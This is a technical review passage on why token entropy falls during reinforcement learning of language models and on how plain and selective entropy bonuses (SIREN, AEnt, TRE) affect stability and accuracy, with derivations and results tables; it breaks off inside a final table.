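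If every sampled token earned the same reward, small training steps would leave entropy unchanged on average. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Rewarding each one changes the entropy by −0.141, +0.332 and +0.321 times the learning rate, respectively. An update on the rarest token has about twice the effect of one on the most likely token, but the model samples the most likely token seven times as often. Weighted by the probabilities, the three changes sum to zero.

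Whether entropy falls or rises therefore depends on which tokens lead to correct answers. If the likely token leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other two 40% of the time, the formula gives an average change in entropy of −0.039 times the learning rate. If the rare token has the 80% success rate instead, and the other two 40%, the change is +0.013 times the learning rate. The fall is about three times the rise, although the gap in success rates is the same, because the average update to a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability.

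Pretrained models tend to give higher probability to steps that lead to correct answers, so training mostly strengthens choices they already favour. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage (how much better it does than the model's average) while training Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which matches the steady fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from their own derivation in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a base model's confidence already matches the reward, entropy will fall even if every update uses fresh samples.

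### How well the formula predicts real training

Cui and colleagues tested their result by treating each whole answer as a single choice. During training, the covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, both starting high and then settling at a lower level.

Later teams compared the covariance with the measured fall in entropy step by step and found little agreement. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the Spearman rank correlation between them was generally small across five training set-ups. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rank cases in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They suspect the optimizer causes the mismatch, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

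On three Qwen2.5 models, Hao and colleagues found Spearman correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 between the covariance estimate and the true change in token-level entropy. They attribute this to the estimate pooling tokens from different prefixes as if every prefix had the same entropy. A token with probability 0.3 is rare where the entropy H is 0.6 nats, because the threshold e^(−H) is 0.55, but likely where H is 2 nats and the threshold is 0.14. Their own formula uses each prefix's entropy separately, and its correlations with the true change were 0.61 to 0.72. Like the covariance estimate, it assumes plain gradient steps, so pooling is probably a bigger source of error than the optimizer.

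*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also works prefix by prefix, and its predictions closely matched the measured changes in entropy. The basic mechanism is therefore well supported, but the pooled covariance does not reliably predict how a particular update will change entropy.

### Which tokens drive the collapse?

A small minority of tokens accounts for most of the change in entropy. Cui and colleagues scored each token by multiplying its log-probability by its advantage, each measured relative to the batch average. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Intervening on just 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens changed the whole entropy curve. Zhang and colleagues found a similar imbalance with their per-prefix measure, for which the mean size of a token's effect was about 0.04 and the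 median about 0.00001.

Jin and colleagues attribute the narrowing to tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens in correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, starting from an entropy of 0.37 nats. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they used only tokens with an advantage of zero or more, and rose to 0.88 when they used only tokens with an advantage of zero or less. In ordinary training it ended at 0.018. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar comparison.

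This result does not follow from the derivation above, because rewarding or punishing every sampled token equally leaves entropy unchanged on average. GRPO's limit on probability changes probably explains it. The limit usually takes effect once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. Among rewarded tokens, the limit therefore mostly blocks updates to rare ones, which would have raised entropy, while among punished tokens it mostly blocks updates that would have lowered entropy.

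Some measurements support this explanation. Hao and colleagues counted the blocked updates in the first ten steps of a run and found that most were on low-probability tokens. When Jin and colleagues removed the limit, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.067 nats, and when they raised only the upper limit, from 20% to 28%, it rose to 0.54. But the limit can't be the whole cause, because entropy still fell to 0.12 nats in a run that used each batch of samples for a single update, where the limit has no effect.

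Rounding can reduce entropy further. Petrenko and colleagues note that common training software stores log-probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around −10 are 0.06 apart. They prove that this rounding makes the ratio of new to old probabilities look too large on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and punished tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. Keeping these values in full precision solves the problem.

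Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute the narrowing to what they call well-mastered positive tokens, which are tokens in correct answers to which the model already gives a probability of at least 0.99. They trained three Qwen3 models with and without these tokens. Entropy gradually fell in the ordinary runs and rose in the runs that left the tokens out.

This experiment shows that such tokens affect entropy, but it is weak evidence that they cause the collapse. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. Rewarding the first lowers entropy by 0.0009 times the learning rate, and rewarding the second raises it by 0.09 times the learning rate. The increase is 99 times as large but happens one ninety-ninth as often, so the two effects cancel on average. Leaving out tokens with probabilities above 0.99 removes the many small reductions and keeps the rare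 large increases, so entropy would rise even in a model that was not collapsing.

The same objection applies to part of the argument by Zhang and colleagues. They conclude that a reduction in entropy is easier to trigger than an increase, because models sample likely tokens more often and rewarding those tokens tends to lower entropy. Reductions are more frequent, but they are also smaller, and the paper's formulas imply that the two balance when the advantage does not depend on the token. A net fall in entropy still requires likely tokens to have higher advantages.

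They ran GRPO with only the updates that raise entropy, then with only those that lower it. In the first run, entropy held steady or rose, but the model's reward improved less. In the second, reward improved quickly at first, but entropy then fell rapidly and exploration later suffered. The entropy-raising updates were more common on connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", and the entropy-lowering ones on words close to the answer, such as "values", "product" and "final". So a method that blocked every update that lowers entropy would also block much of the learning.

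### Diversity and calibration

Jin and colleagues also measured how the diversity of a model's answers changes as entropy falls. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: one with no entropy term, two with entropy bonuses (β = 0.001 and β = 0.002), and one with an entropy penalty (λ = 0.001). At intervals during training, they sampled answers to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. They measured diversity as the share of distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the answers.

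Diversity followed entropy closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.89 in the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiment, which varied the number of updates per batch instead. Within one model's training, token-level entropy is therefore a good indicator of how varied the wording is. The result is much weaker evidence about semantic diversity, because the diversity score can't distinguish a new method from a new phrasing.

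Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The researchers compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, correct answers usually had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both kinds had higher probabilities and the gap between them was smaller, so the model's confidence was higher but less useful for spotting errors. The entropy penalty made calibration worse and the bonuses made it better, in the same order as their effects on entropy.

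Part of this narrowing follows from the fall in entropy. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so as nearly every token approaches certainty, the averages for correct and incorrect answers must move closer together. The measure also shows only how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, not whether the model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

Entropy did not reliably predict accuracy. Across the differently trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Spearman correlation between entropy and pass@1 was between −0.15 and 0.09 on four of the five mathematics benchmarks, and 0.42 on AIME 2024. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, although the model had trained only on mathematics. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.63 for the Qwen model and −0.83 for the Llama model.

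### Does low entropy hold accuracy back?

Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. If one method solves a problem more often than another, a model that improves will choose it more often, and its entropy will fall. This fall could plausibly also stop the model from improving further, because GRPO has nothing to compare when the model's eight answers to a problem are all alike.

Cui and colleagues argue that losing entropy limits how accurate a model can become, and their formula gives that limit. But the formula describes runs in which entropy was left alone. When they intervened, they found no relation between entropy level and accuracy. A bonus strong enough to keep entropy steady did not outperform the other runs, although limiting updates on a few high-scoring tokens raised both entropy and accuracy.

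The runs by Jin and colleagues give the clearest comparison. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers sampled per question. The third run applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value.

| Run | Final H (nats) | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Bonus below 0.37 nats | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
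| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The third run more than doubled the model's pass@1 while its entropy ended close to where it began, so a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. Low entropy also did little harm to pass@1. The last two runs differ in final entropy by a factor of 60, but in pass@1 by less than half a point.

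On pass@64, however, the two runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 nats scored lower than the two trained runs that kept more entropy. In the run that used only advantages of zero or more, pass@64 fell slightly below its level before training, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it had occasionally solved before. A separate run on only 616 similar problems ended with a fifth of the entropy of the run on the full set. Its pass@1 was one point higher, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower.

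Petrenko and colleagues compared several algorithms, including on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks in simulated apps. Test accuracy rose with cumulative entropy, the total over training up to that point, and they think the final level of entropy is the wrong thing to measure. Runs whose entropy collapsed early did much worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps ended up about equally accurate. This fits the idea that entropy matters while the model is still searching for better answers.

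That evidence is a correlation across runs that used different algorithms, which can affect accuracy in ways other than by changing entropy. The experiments that change entropy directly have a similar weakness. For example, training only on advantages of zero or less keeps entropy high by never reinforcing a correct answer. Its lower pass@1 could come from the missing reinforcement, which could hide any benefit of the extra entropy.

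## What does a plain entropy bonus do in reinforcement learning?

Training with a verifier usually lowers token-level entropy, and the obvious countermeasure is to add an entropy bonus to the loss. A plain bonus applies one fixed coefficient β to the entropy over the whole vocabulary at every position of every answer. If β is small, the bonus changes almost nothing, and if β is large, the model loses its ability to write. In the narrow range between, the bonus keeps entropy up but rarely makes the model much more accurate.

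### Too little and too much

Cui and colleagues tried four values of the bonus coefficient β. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little influence on entropy. At 0.005, entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. At 0.01, only twice as large, entropy exploded.

A coefficient that works in one set-up can also fail in another. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems. A β of 0.001 did almost nothing to stop the usual early fall in entropy. A β of 0.005, which held entropy steady for Cui and colleagues, made entropy explode by step 40 of a planned 714.

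Two differences in the training recipe probably contributed. Jiang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. With two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73, which weakens the reward relative to the bonus. They also raised GRPO's upper limit on probability changes, from 20% to 28%, which increases entropy even without a bonus. Training software can also differ, and Petrenko and colleagues found that its rounding affects both stability and entropy.

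*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that trained a search agent in a series of runs on one or a few GPUs. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third.

### What an explosion looks like

Jiang and colleagues compared the original model with the model after its entropy exploded, using a problem from the 2024 AIME. The original model put nearly all the probability for the first token of the answer on a few sensible choices. After the explosion, the distribution was almost uniform over the vocabulary, and many of the top-ranked tokens made no sense as a first word. Entropy was therefore close to its maximum of 11.9 nats, whereas the same model started at 0.37 nats in the runs by Jin and colleagues.

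The original model wrote coherent solution steps. Its entropy was low except at a few positions, often words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that set the direction of the next step. The exploded model wrote strings of mostly meaningless tokens, with high entropy at nearly every position. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same end state with β = 0.05, where entropy climbed to its theoretical maximum.

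Such episodes may also have causes other than a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports recurrent entropy spikes in standard GRPO training of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A method that damped the spikes also reduced nonsense, repetition and filler in the agents' text, as graded by GPT-4. In some set-ups, then, a bonus may be worsening an instability that training already has.

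### Stray tokens are a cheap source of entropy

A plain entropy bonus goes wrong partly because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose a model is certain of its next token, and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to a single alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it is spread evenly over 150,000 tokens, entropy rises by 0.175 nats, about three times as much. A single alternative would need a probability of 4.2% to add the same amount. The bonus is therefore larger when probability is scattered over tokens that make no sense than when the same amount goes to one sensible alternative.

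*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this tail leakage. The increase in probability is negligible for any one invalid token but substantial across 100,000 of them.

A calculation shows why the usable range of β can be so narrow. Suppose that on a hard problem one token leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and the others never do. The distribution that maximises expected reward plus β times entropy gives each token a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the token's expected reward. The table shows the total probability of choosing a token that never leads to a correct answer.

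| β | 9 worthless alternatives | 150,000 worthless alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | under 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 0.0075 | 0.0015% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 87% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 99.9% |

With 150,000 alternatives, doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 turns a harmless bonus into a ruinous one. The threshold rises with the reward. If the good token led to a correct answer half the time, worthless tokens would take over near β = 0.04 instead of 0.008. The calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling of advantages and treats the position as an isolated choice, so it explains why the threshold is sharp but can't predict where it falls in a real run.

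Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, tested an entropy bonus in a simulated task with 100,000 actions. The bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but gave no gain when five or fewer were.

The left-hand column of the table is closer to the settings in which entropy bonuses became known as useful. Huang and colleagues point out that an Atari game has about ten actions, and a random action usually leaves the player able to keep playing. In the standard simulated robots that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison, an agent controls three to six continuous quantities for a few hundred to about a thousand steps. A bonus there typically widens a bell curve around the current action, so the extra entropy goes to slightly different movements, many of which work nearly as well. Tokens have no such ordering, so a bonus over the vocabulary cannot favour near-synonyms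 of a good token over unrelated fragments.

### Long answers multiply the damage

The other reason is length. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a stray token, a 32-token answer has a 72% chance of containing none, but a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. Huang and colleagues give the general formula (1 − ε)^T for the chance that a reasoning chain of T tokens contains no invalid tokens, where ε is the probability of producing one at each step.

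Even small leaks matter when responses are as long as those of current reasoning models. A leak of 0.01% per token leaves a 1,000-token answer intact 90% of the time but an 8,192-token answer only 44% of the time.

The formula assumes that every stray token ruins the answer, which is too pessimistic, since a model can sometimes ignore a misplaced word. If only one stray token in ten ruins the answer, a 1% leak leaves 37% of 1,000-token answers intact. But the formula also assumes that the leak stays constant, which may be too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strange token makes the model less certain what should follow, so the next token is more likely to be strange as well.

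Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different caps on the number of tokens per answer. They used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With caps of 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With caps of 4,096 tokens or more on MATH, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, even the smallest bonus had stopped helping at a cap of 512 tokens.

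The strongest bonus, β = 0.01, lowered accuracy on Countdown by 30 points even when answers were capped at 32 tokens. At a cap of 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 64.1% to approximately zero.

This experiment supports the link with length, but not every detail of the explanation. The cap sets only a maximum, so it doesn't show how long the answers were. The survival formula also doesn't apply directly to the reported scores, because in testing the model sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that together had 70% of the probability. A 1% leak would never appear in a test answer, so the damage must have come through training, where the model sampled from the full distribution. Stray tokens in training can make an otherwise sound answer fail, which makes the verifier's reward less informative about which reasoning was good. At high coefficients, an entropy explosion also flattens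 the distribution so much that the 70% rule no longer removes the nonsense.

Most training code averages the entropy over positions, but the bonus's weight relative to the reward still depends on length, because the original GRPO loss also averages the reward term over the answer's tokens. Multiplying both averages by the answer length T shows that training in effect weighs the reward for the whole answer against β times the *sum* of the token entropies. With β = 0.005 and a 1,000-token answer, an extra 0.2 nats at each position is worth 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the full difference in reward between a wrong answer and a right one before GRPO's rescaling.

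GRPO's limit on probability changes does not restrain the bonus either, because it cuts off only the reward gradient. The bonus's gradient continues through all the remaining updates on that batch.

### A bound on the cost of the bonus

Shen gives a formal version of the argument about vocabulary and length. The result concerns a model that has almost finished training, in the sense that the gradient of reward plus bonus has size at most ε (here a measure of the gradient, unrelated to the leak above). In this report's notation, the gap between the model's expected reward and the best possible is at most

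ε² / (2βC) + β(T ln V − ln N)

Here V is the vocabulary size, T the maximum length, N the number of optimal answers and C a factor specific to the model and the prompt. The first term is the benefit of the bonus. It contains ε squared, whereas Shen's corresponding bound without a bonus shrinks in proportion to ε, so this term is an improvement when the gradient is small. The second term is the drawback, which grows with the length and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and falls when there are more correct answers.

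The bound shows the direction of each effect but is much too loose to predict a loss of accuracy. With Shen's settings of β = 0.002 and at most 3,072 tokens, T ln V is about 36,600. The second term is then about 73, unless the number of correct answers is astronomically large, while a model whose total reward is between 0 and 1 can't fall short by more than 1.

The bound is loose because the proof replaces the model's actual entropy with the largest possible entropy, that of random tokens. Without that step, the second term is β times the difference between the model's actual whole-answer entropy and ln N. For a 1,000-token answer with 0.3 nats per token, the model's entropy is 300 nats, so with β = 0.002 the loss in reward is at most 0.6. That is still large compared with a reward of 1, but it is smaller if the entropy is spread over many correct answers rather than nonsense.

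### Does the bonus push hardest on the tail?

Hu and colleagues propose a different measure of the problem. The gradient of entropy with respect to the model's weights is a sum over tokens, in which the change in each token's probability is multiplied by a factor of 1 + ln π. This factor is large and negative for unlikely tokens. Their proposition adds up its absolute value over all tokens with probability below a threshold δ:

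total ≥ (V − 1/δ) · |1 + ln δ|

Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more. At least V − 1/δ tokens are therefore in the tail, and each contributes at least |1 + ln δ|. For Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 output tokens and δ = 0.0001, the tail contributes at least about 1.17 million in total. Hu and colleagues add that the bonus applies this pressure at every token of an answer, so it accumulates with length.

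The sum omits the other factor in each product, which is how much a change in the weights affects the token's probability. This factor is tiny for a tail token. The effect of the bonus on a token's logit is −π(ln π + H), where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy, so the large logarithm is multiplied by a small probability. Shen's derivation of the policy gradient contains the same scaling.

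Suppose a model assigns a probability of about 0.99 to its most likely token, 0.01 to one alternative, and one in ten billion to each of 150,000 tail tokens.

| Measure | The one alternative | All 150,000 tail tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the factors, ignoring signs | 3.6 | 3.3 million |
| Total upward push on the logits, with β = 1 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |

The sum of factors makes the tail look about a million times as important as the alternative, but the actual push on the tail's logits is about 130 times weaker than the push on the alternative's. At the start of training, a bonus therefore mostly raises the probability of plausible alternatives. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity their sum omits is generally small for tail tokens. They use the sum to diagnose how the objective distributes pressure, and do not claim that the update must diverge.

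The tail fills up partly because the push on it grows with the probability already there. Once 1% of the probability is spread over 150,000 tail tokens, the total push on them is 0.16, more than three times the push on a single alternative with the same 1%.

The other part is probably that the same network weights produce all the logits, so the logits are not independent. A change that makes the model less confident overall can act like a higher temperature and raise the whole tail at once. In the example above, dividing every logit by 1.5 would raise the tail's share of the probability from 0.0015% to 3%, and dividing by 2 would raise it to 58%. The gradients from a few plausible alternatives could start this flattening, and the tail would then gain far more than its own gradient would produce.

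An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the idea that the harm from an entropy bonus comes from the tail of unlikely tokens, whatever the mechanism. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already writes long chains of reasoning, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. It scored 57.9% on AIME 2024 without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1% with a bonus restricted to the most likely tokens. Excluding the tail removed the harm but barely improved on using no bonus. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

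### When a plain bonus does no harm

In three studies, adding an entropy bonus with a small fixed coefficient changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The table shows the average percentage of sampled answers that were correct. Jiang and colleagues' figures are averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and Shen's over six.

| Study and model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
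| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 |
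| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 |

Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.001, as did Huang and colleagues, and Shen used 0.002 for the first of the two models. In the first two studies, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gained slightly and the smaller or weaker models lost slightly. But Shen's small models gained, so model size alone does not explain the differences. Jiang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its accuracy on the test problems, as did Shen. This tends to inflate all the scores and makes gaps of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

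An entropy bonus may also speed up training in a way that average scores don't show. In Shen's runs, training with a bonus matched ordinary GRPO's best score after 49 GPU hours instead of 57 on the first model, and after 215 instead of 237 on the second. The benefit did not last. On the first model, entropy was stable for about 175 steps and then began to fluctuate widely, and scores stopped improving at about the same point. A fixed coefficient that suits the start of training can therefore become unsuitable later, when the balance between the reward and the bonus has changed.

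Some successful systems have also used entropy terms. Hu and colleagues cite Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model whose developers controlled entropy to keep the model from settling too early, and a project that trained a model on a single example with an entropy bonus. Hu and colleagues also retrained three models with Skywork-OR1's method and compared the results with ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 48.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 62.5% to 63.5% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but fell from 41.2% to 40.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons test a complete training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the entropy term. Cui and colleagues note that most recent systems leave the bonus out because it is too sensitive to its coefficient.

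## Does an entropy bonus work when it is applied selectively?

A plain entropy bonus covers the whole vocabulary, acts at every position and has no upper limit. SIREN (Jiang and colleagues), AEnt (Shen) and TRE (Huang and colleagues) restrict the bonus. In their developers' tests, models trained with each method were more accurate than models trained ordinarily or with a plain bonus, usually by one to three percentage points. It is less clear which restriction produces the gain, or how much of it independent tests would reproduce.

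### Counting only the likely tokens

All three methods choose a set S of likely tokens at each position, rescale the probabilities inside it so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the result:

π̃ᵢ = πᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼ, with i and j in S

H̃ = −Σᵢ π̃ᵢ ln π̃ᵢ

The training loss then rewards H̃ in place of H. The methods choose S differently.

| Method | Tokens in S |
|---|---|
| SIREN | The smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p |
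| TRE-P | The same rule, with p = 0.99 |
| TRE-K | The K most likely tokens, with K = 2 |
| AEnt | The whole vocabulary except the least likely 25% or 33% of tokens |

Suppose the leading token has probability 0.9, one sensible alternative has 0.095, and 150,000 tail tokens share the remaining 0.005. The table shows how a bonus with a coefficient of 1 changes the logits, in units of the learning rate.

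| Entropy computed over | Leading token | Alternative | All tail tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vocabulary | −0.27 | +0.19 | +0.08 |
| The two likely tokens | −0.19 | +0.19 | 0 |

The plain bonus spends almost a third of its upward push on the tail, and the restricted bonus spends none.

The restriction slows the shift of probability to tail tokens but doesn't stop it. Lowering the leading token's logit raises the probability of every token outside S, because the softmax rescales all the probabilities. If the logits in this example were independent, each tail token's probability would still grow by about 16% per unit of learning rate, compared with 22% under the plain bonus.

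A rule based on total probability can also fail once the tail has grown. If the two likely tokens add up to only 0.98 and the tail has 0.02, a set that must reach 0.99 has to include half of the tail, or 75,000 tokens. Choosing exactly two tokens avoids this problem, but the bonus then promotes the second token even where only one makes sense. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, the average probability of the most likely token fell to about 0.67 partway through training with TRE-K. With TRE-P it recovered to about 0.9. TRE-P adds no bonus where one token already has a probability of 0.99, so it also restricts which positions receive one.

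TRE multiplies H̃ by ln V / ln |S| so that its maximum equals that of the full entropy. For two tokens and Qwen2.5's vocabulary, the factor is 17.2, so TRE's β of 0.001 acts like 0.017 on the two-token entropy. A plain bonus with β = 0.01 reduced Countdown accuracy to about zero, so the restricted bonus tolerates a much larger coefficient. The paper's equation is correct, but its pseudocode omits a minus sign, which would turn the bonus into a penalty.

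AEnt's restriction is much weaker. It drops a third of the vocabulary, which leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. The dropped tokens have almost no probability in a healthy model, so H̃ and H should be nearly equal. In Shen's simulated task, the restricted bonus helped even where the plain bonus had given no gain, but it dropped at least 98% of the actions.

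*ACPO* (2026) also objects to full-vocabulary entropy because its gradient changes the probabilities of tokens that the model did not sample, and these changes may not agree with the reward's update to the sampled token. *ACPO* instead uses a substitute that depends on the distribution near its most likely tokens, and it treats successful and unsuccessful answers differently.

### Do only a few positions matter?

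In most reasoning text the next token is nearly certain at most positions, and a few positions have several plausible continuations. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, call the uncertain tokens forking tokens, because they can send the reasoning in different directions. Their method ranks all the tokens in a batch by entropy and applies the reinforcement-learning update only to the top 20%:

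loss at position t = (ordinary loss at t) × 1 if Hₜ is in the top 20%, and × 0 otherwise

This loss contains no entropy bonus, but it is relevant because if most of the learning comes from a fifth of the positions, a bonus could also act on those positions alone. Three other groups have compared the method with training on every token. The table shows the average percentage of sampled answers that were correct.

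| Group | Model and test | All tokens | High-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths benchmarks | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1 | 62.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5 | 73.6 |
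| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.9 |

Ignoring 80% of the tokens changed accuracy by 1.3 points at most, so most positions contribute little to learning. This is partly because the update moves a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. Even without a mask, a token with a probability of 0.999 produces a push of only 0.001 times its advantage. The results give little support to the stronger idea that training only on forking tokens improves accuracy. They don't settle the question, because all of these models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Jiang and colleagues read the original work as suggesting that larger models may benefit more.

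SIREN applies the idea to the entropy bonus with what it calls a peak-entropy mask. For each response it finds a cut-off q, a chosen quantile of the restricted entropies H̃ₜ, and averages only the positions at or above it:

H̄ = Σₜ mₜH̃ₜ / Σₜ mₜ, where mₜ = 1 if H̃ₜ ≥ q and 0 otherwise

The denominator counts only the selected positions. If the mask selects 200 tokens of a 1,000-token response, each one has a weight of 1/200 instead of 1/1,000, so the bonus is five times as strong there. In a sample of responses, the mask often selected words that open a step, such as "Given", "To" and "Consider", but also mathematical words such as "product" and "equation".

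Yang and colleagues also conclude that the bonus should act token by token, not uniformly over the sequence, because entropy is spread unevenly along an answer. But high entropy does not always mark an important choice. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, found common function words among both the high-entropy and the low-entropy tokens. They argue that rewarding every high-entropy position therefore wastes much of the effort on trivial wording choices.

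### Aiming for a level of entropy

A plain bonus always pays for more entropy, however much there already is. SIREN replaces it with a squared distance from a target, so that training minimises

L + β(H̄ − H₀)²

where H₀ is the value of H̄ at the first training step. Differentiating the second term shows that it behaves like a bonus whose coefficient is 2β(H₀ − H̄). With β = 0.005, the effective coefficient is 0.002 when entropy is 0.2 nats below its starting value, and zero at the starting value. Above it the coefficient is negative, so the term becomes an entropy penalty. A fixed bonus of 0.005 had made entropy explode on the same model.

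Other methods keep the ordinary bonus and adjust its coefficient during training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) sets a target entropy of 0.2 nats and a coefficient that starts at zero. The coefficient rises by 0.005 per step while entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount while entropy is above it. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. In the Skywork team's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy mostly stayed above 0.2 nats while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving.

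AEnt uses a band instead of a single target. After each step, the coefficient changes by

κ · max(H_low − H̃, 0) − κ · max(H̃ − H_high, 0)

and training then clips it to a fixed range. In one of Shen's set-ups the band was 0.15 to 0.24 nats and κ was 0.002. At an entropy of 0.05 nats, the coefficient would rise by 0.0002 per step, so going from its starting value of 0.002 to 0.003 would take five steps. In the set-up with the 7-billion-parameter model, the lower end of the band was zero. Entropy can't be negative, so there the rule could lower the coefficient but never raise it.

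*EntroPIC* (2025) borrows a standard method from engineering, the proportional-integral controller, which also runs thermostats and motors. Its control signal is

α = K_p e + K_i Σ e

where e is the current entropy minus the target, the sum adds up past errors, and K_p and K_i are fixed gains. The first term responds to the current error. On its own it would let entropy settle below the target, because training keeps pulling entropy down and only a lasting error produces a lasting counter-push. The second term keeps growing until the error disappears. EntroPIC uses the signal to reweight rewarded and punished answers, so it needs no entropy bonus. SIREN's squared distance corresponds to the first term, and the rules in Skywork and AEnt, which accumulate adjustments, are closer to the second.

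Jin and colleagues used an adjustable coefficient that switched on a bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. This barely changed pass@1 and mainly raised pass@64. Shen compared AEnt's adjustable coefficient with a constant one and found similar test scores. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply partway through training and answers grew longer, with repeated reasoning. The adjustable coefficient prevented this, so it helped more with stability and answer length than with accuracy.

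### Results in the developers' own tests

The next table gives the average percentage of sampled answers that were correct, across six mathematics benchmarks for AEnt and five for SIREN.

| Method | Model and test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Selective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| SIREN | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
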